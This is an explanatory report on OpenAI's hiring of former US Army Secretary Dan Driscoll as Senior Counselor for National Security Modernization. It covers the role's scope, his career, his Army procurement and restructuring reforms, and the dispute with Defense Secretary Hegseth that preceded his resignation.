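# OpenAI's appointment of former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll

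## What did OpenAI announce, and who is Dan Driscoll?

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll would join it as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. Driscoll had been Secretary of the Army, the civilian head of the US Army, until September 2, when he left after months of tension with his superior, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, develops the GPT family of AI models and the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and now operates through a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

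### The job

Driscoll is the first person to hold the post, which OpenAI presented as a new addition, as Carter reported in *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (2026). OpenAI wrote that he will advise "on how advanced AI can strengthen national and cyber security" alongside its senior leadership and outside partners. He is to focus particularly on working with US allies on the responsible use of AI.

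He will also work with people in governments, industry, universities and allied institutions on what the company calls "practical modernization initiatives". These are meant to support "democratic AI", OpenAI's phrase for AI that the United States and other democracies build and govern. In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) described this work as advising OpenAI's public and private partners on modernizing their policy and strategy.

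Driscoll's remaining duty is to help OpenAI's own teams understand the operational needs of national security institutions around the world. These institutions might need a model that runs on a network with no internet connection, or answers that a staff officer can trace to their source before a commander acts on them. Engineers who have only built products for consumers and offices may not think of these needs.

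Armed forces use the word "modernization" for replacing old weapons, software and procedures with newer ones, so the title could cover almost anything an army buys. In the company's press release, Driscoll gave modest examples and mentioned no weapons. He said AI would help people in national security by "cutting through paperwork", making sense of more information and getting answers to the right person faster. Making sense of more information could mean analyzing intelligence as well as sorting personnel files, so his examples don't establish a limit on the job.

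Driscoll also said in his statement that national security requirements are "changing faster than at any time in the past fifty ...", and that he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the United States had an "extraordinary opportunity" to work with other countries on spreading democratic AI.

Much of the announcement thus concerns allies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*, interpreted helping them as Driscoll's main task, and reported OpenAI's statement that the hire builds on Daybreak, its cyber defence programme. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026), Reuters instead reported the appointment in the context of OpenAI's growing classified work for the US government. The two accounts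 are compatible because OpenAI named allies as the focus but also referred to "governments" and "national security institutions" without excluding those of the United States, so its description of the duties does not rule out a role for Driscoll in the company's work for the Pentagon.

### What remains undisclosed

EconoTimes noted that Reuters did not report Driscoll's start date, supervisor, pay or projects at OpenAI. Driscoll did not answer Rogelberg's request for comment, and coverage later in November does not appear to have provided these details.

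OpenAI did not give a start date, but it wrote that Driscoll "will join", which suggests he had not started work on the day of the announcement.

OpenAI did not say whom Driscoll would report to, which is a more serious omission because an adviser's influence depends heavily on who listens to him. The company said he would work "with senior leadership", which could mean working closely with Altman or meeting occasionally with the policy staff. OpenAI has been more forthcoming about other hires. When it recruited Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in June 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that he would start on July 6 and report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

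The lack of information about pay is less surprising, since companies seldom publish what they pay advisers. The form of the pay would matter more than the amount, because shares would give Driscoll a personal stake in how much OpenAI sells to governments, which a fixed fee largely would not.

It is also unclear whether the post is full-time. Companies give the title "counselor" both to salaried staff and to outsiders they consult a few days a month, and the duties OpenAI described would suit either arrangement. Daybreak is the only programme that OpenAI itself connected with the hire. Reuters identified no specific deployment of OpenAI's models tied to the position, and it did not say whether Driscoll's remit is limited to the company's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, under which OpenAI's models run on classified networks.

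### An adviser's powers

A counselor makes recommendations to the people who decide. Driscoll has a law degree, and Americans often address lawyers as "counselor", but the title here has nothing to do with practising law, since OpenAI described no legal duties.

An executive, by contrast, manages staff and a budget and answers for results. OpenAI gave George Osborne, a former British finance minister, this kind of job in December 2025. He became head of "OpenAI for Countries", which works with governments to build data centres and other AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). OpenAI also put Ball in charge of a new group, Strategic Futures, which studies the risks of advanced AI and its effects on jobs.

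OpenAI has separate managers for its US government business. Its OpenAI for Government unit supplies US agencies with products such as ChatGPT Gov and the coding tool Codex. The company has also advertised a senior job, *Head of Government Cyber Integration*, to lead its cyber work with government. That work involves product, research, security and legal staff, among others. Driscoll's area overlaps with these jobs, but OpenAI has not announced that anyone in them will report to him.

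Board directors, by contrast, oversee the company's management, vote on its largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive. Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who had led both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board and its new Safety and Security Committee in June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). The committee is now part of the nonprofit's board and governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, as the OpenAI Foundation explained when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to both bodies. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board.

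Rogelberg treated Nakasone and Driscoll as part of one trend, the arrival of former military officials at OpenAI. That fairly describes whom the company recruits, but the two men have very different powers. Nakasone joined the board, which can overrule management. Under the terms OpenAI has published, Driscoll cannot sign a contract, set a price or hold back a model. He can try to persuade the people who do, and he can introduce them to officials abroad whom he met in office. His influence will depend on the access he gets, and OpenAI has not said whom he reports to.

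### What a Secretary of the Army does

Despite its title, Driscoll's old job as Secretary of the Army has not been a cabinet position for decades. The president nominates the secretary and the Senate confirms the choice, but the secretary works under the Secretary of Defense, who can overrule him. Congress created the office in 1947, when it split the Department of War and placed the separate services under a single defence chief.

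The secretary is in effect the Army's chief executive. Federal law makes him responsible for its people, reserves, bases, equipment, communications and money. He decides how the Army recruits and trains soldiers and what it buys for them, and he defends its budget before the Secretary of Defense and Congress. He sits on the Defense Acquisition Board, a senior Pentagon body that reviews major weapons purchases. The Army's top general, the chief of staff, works directly for him.

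As Army secretary, Driscoll oversaw nearly one million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilian employees, according to OpenAI figures reported by Constantin. The soldiers include the regular Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. Most members of the Guard and Reserve serve part-time.

The Secretary of the Army prepares and equips troops but does not command them in battle. Orders for military operations go from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the heads of the combatant commands, such as Central Command, which covers the Middle East. If the president sends an Army brigade to that region, the Secretary of the Army is responsible for providing its soldiers, training, vehicles and radios, and for keeping replacements coming, while the general at Central Command tells it where to go and whom to fight.

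As Army secretary, Driscoll ran a very large institution and bought equipment for it, which is the experience most relevant to a job about modernization. He did not direct military campaigns, though official statements could give that impression. OpenAI credited him with overseeing the Army's "operations, modernization, and resources". When he resigned, the White House praised his leadership "during historic military operations", in a statement that appears in GovCon Wire's *Dan Driscoll Resigns as Army Secretary*.

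Some of Driscoll's best-known work fell outside his role as Army secretary. In November 2025, President Donald Trump sent him to Kyiv to discuss a plan for ending the war between Russia and Ukraine, a task normally given to diplomats. For about a year he was also acting director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, the Justice Department agency that enforces federal gun laws.

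### Before the Pentagon

Driscoll was born in 1986 in Boone, in the mountains of western North Carolina, and grew up in nearby Banner Elk. His grandfather decoded messages in the Second World War, and his father fought as an infantryman in Vietnam. Driscoll earned a bachelor's degree from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2007, and the Army commissioned him as an officer that August.

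Driscoll served in the Army for less than four years. He deployed to Iraq with the 10th Mountain Division from October 2009 to July 2010, serving in the cavalry, which scouts ahead of larger forces. He also completed Ranger School, the Army's demanding course in small-unit leadership. He left in March 2011 as a first lieutenant, the second-lowest officer rank, and had never worked at Army headquarters.

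Driscoll then attended Yale Law School with help from the G.I. Bill, the federal programme that pays for veterans' education. There he met JD Vance, a fellow student and former Marine who became vice president in 2025. The two men stayed close, and Driscoll later served as a senior adviser to Vance, Air Force Times reported. Their friendship is a large part of how a former lieutenant came to run the Army at 38. Driscoll also worked in a legal clinic for veterans at Yale and interned with the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee. He graduated in 2014.

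He then worked in finance rather than law. He joined BlackArch Partners, an investment bank, and by 2018 he was director of business innovation at the investment firm 100watt. He later became chief operating officer of another investment firm, Flex Capital. Air Force Times described his background as venture capital (buying stakes in young companies) and private equity (buying whole established ones). This background is useful for judging suppliers, but it is not technical, and his known career before 2025 includes no work building AI systems.

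Driscoll ran for elected office once. He entered the race to succeed Mark Meadows, the Republican congressman for the far west of North Carolina, after Meadows announced in December 2019 that he would leave his seat. Driscoll campaigned on national security, lower taxes, deregulation and Trump's border wall. By February 2020 he had raised nearly $500,000, much of it from the With Honor Fund, a group that supports veterans who run for office. In the Republican primary that March he won 7,768 votes, or 8.6 percent, and finished sixth of twelve candidates.

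Trump chose him as Army secretary in December 2024, a month after winning the presidential election. At his confirmation hearing on January 30, 2025, Driscoll told senators that his top priorities were recruiting and "reinvigorating the defense industrial base", the companies and factories that supply the armed forces. He proposed attracting recruits by means other than money, such as a larger programme of military training in high schools. He also promised to be "the soldiers' secretary of the Army", rather than of its generals or bureaucracy. He recalled that in Iraq, leaders' decisions had often made no sense to the soldiers who had to live with them.

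The hearing was milder than most that winter. Several senators pressed Driscoll to follow the law if Trump gave him an illegal order, but he rejected the hypothetical. Democrats offered limited criticism, and most of it concerned Trump's policies rather than Driscoll's qualifications, although Air Force Times pointed out that he had never held a senior military or civilian post in the Defense Department.

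On February 25, 2025, the Senate confirmed Driscoll by 66 votes to 28, with 16 Democratic votes in favour, making him the youngest person it had ever confirmed to lead the Army. He had much broader Senate support than his new boss, Hegseth, who had become Secretary of Defense a month earlier only because Vance, as vice president, broke a 50–50 tie.

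## What did Driscoll change as Army Secretary?

During his eighteen months in office, Driscoll tried to get the Army to buy cheaper weapons and software more quickly. He merged commands, ended a large vehicle programme and rewrote the rules for buying software. Congress kept paying for some of the aircraft he wanted to drop, and several of his buying reforms were still too new to judge when he left.

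### Slow purchases and cheap drones

When the Army buys major equipment, officers have traditionally first written a long document listing everything a new vehicle or radio must do. Congress then sets aside money for that programme alone, and a contractor designs something to match. Soldiers may wait a decade for the result. Makers of small drones can change their designs within weeks, and both armies in Ukraine have used cheap drones to destroy tanks worth millions of dollars.

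Driscoll told Fox News in May 2025 that the Army had learned from Ukraine that the old way of fighting would no longer be enough, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force*. In *Letter to the Force* (2025), Driscoll and General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, warned that autonomous weapons were becoming deadlier and cheaper, and that the Army's own processes could not keep up.

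Speaking to reporters, Driscoll also blamed lobbyists and "parochial interests" for keeping unwanted equipment in the budget year after year, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders ‘comprehensive transformation’ of US Army, merging offices and cutting weapons*. Lawmakers have a reason to keep funding equipment made in their districts, even if the Army no longer wants it.

The letter of May 1, 2025 launched the Army Transformation Initiative, a programme to merge commands, cancel older weapons and buy newer technology faster. Driscoll was not solely responsible for it. Hegseth had ordered most of the measures the day before, and the Army had been pursuing many of them for months or years, as Defense One's *One year in, Army’s transformation efforts are under fire* (2026) reported.

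### Merged commands and smaller units

The reorganization went furthest at headquarters. On October 1, 2025, the Army merged Futures Command and Training and Doctrine Command into the Transformation and Training Command, under a four-star general in Austin, Texas. Futures Command had worked on weapons and concepts for future wars, while Training and Doctrine Command trained soldiers and wrote the manuals on how to fight. Before the merger, one command could design a new kind of drone unit while the other ran the schools that would have to train its soldiers.

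Two months later it combined Forces Command, Army North and Army South into a Western Hemisphere Command. The dates come from *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026), a study by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan office that researches policy for Congress.

The Army is also converting infantry brigades of about 4,500 soldiers into "mobile" brigades of about 1,900, which are meant to move faster and be harder to find. This work began before Driscoll's initiative, and the Army had converted eight brigades by late October 2025. It also closed seven air cavalry squadrons, which use helicopters to scout ahead of larger forces.

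R.D. Hooker, a critic quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calculated that closing one squadron in each aviation brigade would remove half of a division's 48 Apache attack helicopters. He called this "a massive reduction in combat power". Hegseth's order had called for swarms of inexpensive drones to make up for fewer helicopters. The Senate Armed Services Committee told the Army to report by February 2026 on which existing technology could take over the squadrons' scouting.

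The mergers are Driscoll's most complete achievement, but nobody has shown that they improved the Army. The Congressional Research Service warned that Congress may be unable to tell whether the new structure is better than the old one unless the Army sets measures of success and reports on them.

### The M10 Booker

Driscoll's clearest cut was the M10 Booker, an armoured vehicle with a 105mm gun. Infantry units wanted a vehicle that could destroy bunkers and machine-gun positions, and the Army first hoped to drop it by parachute from a C-130 transport plane. The Army then asked for more protection and firepower, which made the vehicle too heavy to drop. In an interview in Army Times' *Dead on arrival* (2025), Driscoll said the Army had helped create a "Frankenstein".

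The Army had planned to buy up to 504 Bookers, and the early ones cost about $12.8 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s M-10 Booker (Formerly Known as Mobile Protected Firepower [MPF]) System* (2025). By the time Driscoll cancelled the programme, the Army had received 26 vehicles and spent at least $1 billion of a planned $4 billion or more. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the finished Bookers were headed for a military warehouse in Alabama.

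Driscoll defended the decision by citing the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a bad project because of the money already spent on it. With the first billion gone, he could still decide whether the remaining $3 billion or so would do more good elsewhere.

That reasoning is sound, but the Booker is a poor example of slow purchasing. The first prototypes arrived 14 months after the Army awarded the contracts, a pace Army Times described as fast and risky. The programme failed because the Army wanted one vehicle to meet incompatible requirements, and buying faster would not have fixed that.

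House appropriators, who draft the chamber's spending bills, accepted the cancellation, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Back Army’s M-10 Booker Cancellation, Rebuke Other Proposed Cuts*. The Congressional Research Service still wanted to know how much money it would save, how infantry brigades would replace the lost firepower and what would happen to small suppliers.

The Booker also illustrates the dispute over the "right to repair", an owner's ability to fix equipment without going back to the manufacturer. The original contract gave the manufacturer most of the maintenance that the Army does itself on other tanks, which raised the cost, according to Overt Defense's *US Army Scraps the M10 Booker* (2025). In his April 2025 order, Hegseth told the Army to seek repair rights in its contracts. Lawmakers considered writing such rights into law for the whole military, but left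 them out of the final defence policy act that December.

### The Apache and the Gray Eagle

Aircraft proved harder to cut. George said that retiring the AH-64D, an older model of the Apache helicopter, would leave the Army with a larger share of aircraft ready to fly, because the old ones are expensive to maintain. Alex Miller, George's chief technology officer, said the Army had not yet decided whether to replace the AH-64Ds with the newer AH-64E.

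The Senate Armed Services Committee liked the savings from flying a single model but complained that the Army had given too few details. Congress then added 12 Apaches to the budget for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026). Army officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that several of the Army's other aviation proposals would depend on the outcome of the 2026 budget.

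Driscoll and George called the Gray Eagle "obsolete". It is a large drone that can watch an area for many hours and carry missiles. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, replied that it had modernized the aircraft despite "low funding priority and an unclear vision" from the Army.

TWZ's *MQ-1C Drones The Army Has Called “Obsolete” Added In New Budget Plan* sets out reasonable arguments on both sides. Even with limited air defences, Houthi fighters in Yemen have shown how vulnerable the similar MQ-9 Reaper is. The Gray Eagle would probably be in greater danger against a stronger enemy. But Ukraine returned its comparable Turkish drones to limited use in 2025, after air defences had largely driven them from the battlefield. The Gray Eagle could also guard Pacific islands far from the front line. In December 2025 the Army asked companies for drones that could take over some of the Gray Eagle's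 work while needing little or no runway.

Congress nonetheless gave the Army $240 million for eight more Gray Eagles, or about $30 million per drone, all for the National Guard. The Guard's lobby group, the National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS), took credit for the funding in *Equipment Add-Ons Included in 2026 Defense Funding*. Driscoll had complained about this kind of lobbying. House appropriators proposed another $240 million for the following year, along with a ban on cancelling the Black Hawk helicopter, according to NGAUS's *HAC Summary FY27 Defense Appropriations* (2026).

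### The missing plan

Some resistance in Congress was about a lack of detail rather than local interests. Representative Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, supported the initiative's aims but told Driscoll and George in June 2025, "we need to see your homework". He wanted the analysis behind the changes, a detailed blueprint and a timeline. House appropriators wrote that month that they could not fully consider the initiative until the Army explained its costs and risks.

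Driscoll estimated that the restructuring could save $48 billion over five years. The Army planned to reinvest the money. Its 2026 budget proposed $4.9 billion in cuts and $8.9 billion in spending on the initiative, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s ‘Invest To Divest’ Strategy For Transformation Plan Includes $4.9 Billion*. The Congressional Research Service found no consolidated list of costs and savings in that budget, so outsiders could not check Driscoll's estimate.

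Driscoll and George also asked for what they called agile funding. Congress normally funds named programmes, so if a better drone appears mid-year, the Army may need permission to buy it with money meant for another. Under agile funding, Congress would fund a category, such as drones, and let the Army choose what to buy within it.

Defense Daily reported that Congress agreed to merge more than a dozen budget lines but refused the full flexibility the Army wanted for drones, counter-drone weapons and electronic warfare. Flexible funds help an army keep up with technology, but they also make it harder for lawmakers to see and control what it buys. The Army asked for this flexibility while it still owed lawmakers a plan.

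By May 2026 Hegseth was questioning parts of the plan too. When asked about the helicopter cuts, he said that parts of the initiative needed "another look". Lawmakers feared that if the Army stopped buying helicopters, factories and suppliers might be unable to restart quickly when it needed more.

A US official told Defense One that the Army already had enough helicopters for the fight it expected and needed the money for ammunition, drones and cyber capabilities. The official also said the Army had sent many experts to brief Congress and had always expected the plan to change. By then Driscoll was also at odds with Hegseth over other matters, and he promised to check that the Army's plans matched Hegseth's strategy.

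### Commercial software first

Driscoll could change some purchasing rules without waiting for Congress. On July 22, 2026, he signed Army Directive 2026-19, which tells the Army to buy software that companies already sell before paying anyone to write its own. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, described the rules. Suppose an Army depot needs a program to keep track of spare parts. The purchase would now go roughly as follows:

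1. The programme manager uses the Software Acquisition Pathway, a Pentagon procedure dating from 2020. The directive makes it compulsory for new software development, and existing projects must switch to it at their next major decision.
2. The manager looks for a finished commercial product, then for one that the Army could adapt by changing its settings. Custom software is a last resort, allowed only if no commercial product can meet a significant part of the need.
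3. If other offices could use the product too, the contracting officer buys it through an Army-wide contract where one exists. Otherwise the officer normally publishes the problem and invites companies to offer solutions. The Army can then sign an "other transaction" agreement, which is free of many ordinary procurement rules.
4. Testers run automated checks while development continues, and accept the seller's own test results where feasible.
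5. Cybersecurity staff monitor the software continuously, so that each update need not wait for a fresh approval. Other Army organizations are to accept the approval instead of repeating the work.

The depot could get its program much sooner this way, and the Army would avoid paying for a worse copy of something already on sale. The Army would also depend more on the seller for test results and future prices. The rules favour companies with finished products, including OpenAI and its competitors.

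Driscoll signed the directive six weeks before he left, and officials have two years to turn it into a permanent regulation. His successor could scrap it before then. Driscoll scrapped the Army's previous software directive when it was little more than two years old.

The Army tried this approach earlier with its new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control, which is meant to give commanders information faster, partly through AI. The Army described its problems with sharing data and left companies to propose solutions, according to its *From Reform To Results*. It hoped this single description could eventually replace more than a thousand documents.

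The Army requested $3.3 billion for the network for fiscal year 2026, and hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. But GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had no detailed schedule or long-term cost estimate. GAO recommended that the Army list which units would get the network each year and make at least a preliminary estimate of its lifetime cost, DefenseScoop reported. Estimating costs is harder while the design is still open, but without an estimate the Army can't know whether it can afford to finish the network.

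### Making drones and buying them

Driscoll's most ambitious drone project was SkyFoundry, in which the Army would use its own facilities to mass-produce small, cheap drones, at first mainly for training. In October 2025, DefenseScoop reported, General James Mingus, then the Army's second-ranking general, promised 10,000 a month "by this time next year, if not more". Defense Daily's *Army Wants SkyFoundry To Manufacture 10,000 Drones Monthly Within A Year* gave a looser deadline of one year after the money arrived.

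Nadia Schadlow argued in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win Drone War* that government factories would undercut the commercial drone industry that the Pentagon was trying to build up. She was responding to a proposal in Congress for a government-owned plant that could make up to a million drones.

The Army had moved towards her position by spring 2026. An official said the Army had always meant to work with companies and that the idea of it making all the drones itself was "probably a bad narrative". The official admitted to Aviation Today (2026) that neither the Army nor the country could yet produce drones on that scale.

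In August 2026, an Army depot in Pennsylvania signed an agreement to make drone components with a company called Darkhive (Grant, 2026, *Tobyhanna Army Depot enters first-of-its-kind arrangement for rapid sUAS component production*). The Army signed this agreement, its first of the kind, only two months before Mingus's deadline, which suggests that SkyFoundry was well behind what he had promised.

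Driscoll also led the creation of online marketplaces for drones and counter-drone equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll submits resignation*. A marketplace lets units choose among several suppliers' products, so the Army doesn't have to pick one drone for everyone and keep it for years.

Another of his programmes is meant to find cheaper interceptors, the missiles or other weapons that shoot drones down. The Army has relied on interceptors costing millions of dollars to stop drones costing a couple of thousand, and an enemy can win that exchange by sending more drones. Driscoll also started FUZE, which follows the venture capital model of backing new technologies early, before the Army is ready to buy them in bulk, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns*.

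Operation Jailbreak dealt with another problem, military systems that can't exchange data. One company's radar may detect a drone but be unable to send the drone's position to another company's gun without custom engineering. Driscoll wanted to connect such systems, drawing on Ukrainian experience. He also worked with large defence contractors on a "Right to Integrate" hackathon and issued a directive on standard interfaces, Executive Gov reported. The interfaces may matter more than the hackathon because they would apply to future purchases, and the Army can refuse to buy products that don't connect.

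Early in his tenure, Driscoll said he would consider it a "success" if a large contractor that failed to become more efficient went out of business. He later conceded that he had "over-blamed" these companies for the Army's technological problems, which is consistent with what he said about the Booker.

Driscoll also invited investment firms to help finance infrastructure on Army bases. Such deals can pay for buildings or power supplies sooner than the Army's construction budget would, but the investors must earn a return, either from the Army or from commercial use of its land.

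### Technology executives in uniform

On June 13, 2025, the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, a rank officers normally reach after many years of service. One, Kevin Weil, was then OpenAI's chief product officer. Bob McGrew, previously OpenAI's chief research officer, was advising Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. The others were Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir and Andrew Bosworth of Meta, both chief technology officers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025).

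Their Army Reserve unit is called Detachment 201, after a code that web servers use. Its members advise senior officers and keep their civilian jobs. George swore in the first four, and Driscoll swore in three more executives in June 2026. By then the Army was describing Weil as OpenAI's former product chief. The new officers must serve at least 112 hours a year, about fourteen working days, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

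Critics objected that the executives' companies sold to the Pentagon or wanted to. Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides for *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). The interviewees strongly supported bringing technical experts into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army had done it. Steve Warren, an Army spokesman, replied that the four would not make purchasing decisions and that the Army had no interest in favouring any company.

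In July 2025, Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. It compared them to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox", MeriTalk reported, and warned that the executives might use inside information to help their employers.

A year later, the Army described stricter rules in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially and have lawyers review each task. They may not help choose suppliers. Miller said that Sankar, for example, could not work on AI programmes as a reservist and had instead helped manage the Army's talent.

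These rules cover what the executives do in uniform. They do not stop an executive from selling to the Pentagon in his civilian job, or from benefiting there from the contacts he makes with generals while on duty. That advantage is hard to measure, and the Army has not answered this part of the objection.

The benefit to the Army is also unclear. The Army credited the first group with work on ammunition supply chains, autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, but published few details. Miller gave a more concrete example, saying the group helped the Army place software developers in combat units such as the 4th Infantry Division, where they could see soldiers' problems firsthand.

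### Ukraine

Driscoll led the federal firearms bureau until April 2026. In November 2025, he went to Kyiv with George and General Chris Donahue, the Army's commander for Europe and Africa. The administration reportedly believed that Russia would be more open to negotiating with US military officials.

Driscoll presented Trump's 28-point peace plan to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv. He then joined Secretary of State Marco Rubio for talks with European officials in Geneva and met Russian officials in Abu Dhabi.

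Driscoll also made the trip for the Army, since he and George wanted to learn from Ukraine's experience with drones, Breaking Defense reported. He had spent less than a year in national office, and the trip gave him direct dealings with Ukrainian, European and Russian officials. The talks did not end the war, and by August 2026 they had stalled.

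## Why did he leave the Pentagon?

Driscoll gave no reason when he resigned, and he thanked Hegseth. But the two men had been at odds for months, mainly over which officers should lead the Army. Anonymous sources blamed that dispute for his departure, though they disagreed about how much it mattered and what Driscoll told the president.

### Friction with Hegseth

Driscoll's Ukraine assignment in November 2025 "raised eyebrows", according to the Washington Examiner's *Dan Driscoll has no intent to resign as Army secretary*. He also talked to journalists outside the conservative outlets that Hegseth's Pentagon prefers. Some US officials told Axios that Hegseth was "suspicious and paranoid" about him, partly because of his friendship with Vance.

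The friction probably began before the trip to Kyiv. Officials told The Washington Post that it dated to the spring of 2025, when people in the administration suggested Driscoll as a possible replacement for Hegseth, according to a summary in Ground News' *Dan Driscoll has no intent to resign as Army Secretary*. Hegseth was facing several controversies at the time. If the officials were right, Hegseth had reason to see Driscoll as a rival well before Trump made Driscoll an envoy. Hegseth's side maintained that he had excellent working relationships with all the service secretaries.

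Hegseth and Driscoll first clashed openly in February 2026, when Hegseth directed Driscoll to fire Colonel David Butler, the Army's head of public affairs and one of Driscoll's senior advisers. Butler had been spokesman for General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a foe of Trump. Fox News reported that Driscoll resisted the pressure, according to Axios' *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns from post*, but Butler still lost his job.

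In late March, The New York Times reported that Hegseth was blocking four Army officers, two women and two Black men, from promotion to brigadier general. According to the report, Driscoll refused to take their names off the promotion list, and Hegseth then removed them himself.

The report was highly controversial because Hegseth has campaigned against diversity programmes, but it does not establish why he objected to these four people. It does suggest that Driscoll had little control over a matter that normally takes up much of an army secretary's time. The Army picks its future commanders from its brigadier generals, and Driscoll could not get his own choices approved.

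### The removal of General George

In early April, Hegseth forced George to retire as chief of staff, more than a year before his term was due to end, and gave no reason. Hegseth also removed General David Hodne, the head of the Transformation and Training Command, and Major General William Green Jr., the Army's top chaplain. A US official told the Washington Examiner that the decisions surprised Driscoll's office. Driscoll was in North Carolina with his children for their spring break.

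Two of these men were central to Driscoll's reforms. George had launched the Army Transformation Initiative with him, and Hodne ran its largest product, a command that was only six months old.

Reporters asked whether Driscoll would leave too. The New York Post had already named a possible successor, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman. On April 7 Driscoll said in a statement, "I have no plans to depart or resign as the Secretary of the Army."

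Nine days later Driscoll testified before a House subcommittee on defence spending. General Christopher LaNeve, who was standing in for George, sat beside him. LaNeve had become the Army's vice chief of staff only in February. Driscoll said he had driven straight from North Carolina to George's house, where "we all gave him a hug". He called George "an amazing, transformational leader", according to the Washington Examiner's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praises ousted senior leader* (2026). Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the full committee, said he personally regretted that George was no longer serving.

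The Washington Examiner later wrote in *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns after monthslong rift with Hegseth* (2026) that Driscoll had publicly broken with Hegseth over George. His testimony that day was more careful. He praised George warmly but did not tell lawmakers that Hegseth had made a mistake. He told them that civilian leaders "get to pick the leaders that they want", and he vouched for LaNeve.

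Driscoll kept losing allies. General Donahue, who had travelled to Kyiv with him and George, unexpectedly stepped down in June. The Army had ten four-star generals on active duty when Hegseth took office and five by the end of August 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns after clashes with Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026).

The changes then affected one of Driscoll's own projects, an Army unit in Europe that had been building its own drones and studying how Ukraine used drones against Russia. Officials said in August that LaNeve had ordered the unit to stop and go back to being an ordinary infantry battalion (Finley and Madhani, 2026, *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll is stepping down after 18 months*). Lawmakers from both parties wrote to Driscoll and LaNeve to express "deep concerns" and ask for an explanation.

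Driscoll had championed the work, so it seems unlikely that he agreed to the order cancelling it. If he didn't, his own subordinate cancelled it and Driscoll could not or would not overrule him. Hegseth also blocked the promotion of more Army generals in the last week of August, according to Semafor's *Army secretary leaves after clashes with Hegseth* (2026).

### The resignation

The Wall Street Journal first reported Driscoll's resignation on August 31, and the White House confirmed it the same day. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly did not say why he was leaving. She called him "highly effective" and said the Army was "more powerful than ever thanks to his work" alongside Trump and Hegseth.

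Driscoll himself posted on X late the next night, calling it "the honor of a lifetime" to have served under Trump and Hegseth and writing that the Army could not have made such progress "without the support of Secretary Hegseth". He gave Wednesday, September 2, as his last full day but did not say why he was leaving, as Finley and Jalonick (2026) noted in *Driscoll offers no reason for his exit as Army secretary*.

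Driscoll's polite farewell is weak evidence about how he and Hegseth got on. He had used the same "honour of a lifetime" phrase in April, when he was denying that he would resign. His thanks did have some basis, since Hegseth had signed the order behind most of the Army's restructuring in 2025.

Everything else about his motives comes from anonymous sources. An Army official told the Associated Press that Driscoll had spoken with Trump about the state of the Army and submitted his resignation. The official declined to elaborate.

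According to Axios, Driscoll left because he felt that others were blocking his efforts to modernize the Army and because he objected to the chaos that followed Hegseth's firing of senior generals. A source in a CNN report by Britzky, Holmes and Liptak said Driscoll had raised concerns in his resignation about the Army's transformation and readiness, and had complained that Hegseth was blocking both by "firing the generals who were responsible".

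That version fits the known events best. The dispute was at first about personnel, and Hegseth did not oppose Driscoll's reforms from the start. It became a dispute about policy when Hegseth removed the general who had launched the reforms with Driscoll and the general who ran the new command, and one of their replacements closed the drone project.

A White House official gave Axios a milder account, saying that the administration had asked Driscoll to stay until after the November midterms and that he had replied he felt it was time to go. This account and the one from CNN's source could both be true, since Driscoll could have complained about Hegseth and also said it was time to leave. But they serve different interests. The White House account presents the departure as a personal choice and spares Trump the question of why he sided with Hegseth, while CNN's source gave a version in which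 Hegseth was responsible.

Semafor's source said that people already expected Driscoll to leave by the end of the year, and that his clashes with Hegseth played a part in his decision. If so, the clashes may explain why he left in August more than why he left at all. The request to stay until November would also be plausible, since he would have been delaying a planned departure by about two months so that the Army did not lose its secretary just before an election and during a war.

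George's removal alone cannot explain the timing, because Driscoll stayed for almost five months afterwards. The end of the drone project and the newly blocked promotions came much closer to his resignation. Either could have finally prompted him to leave, though no source has said so.

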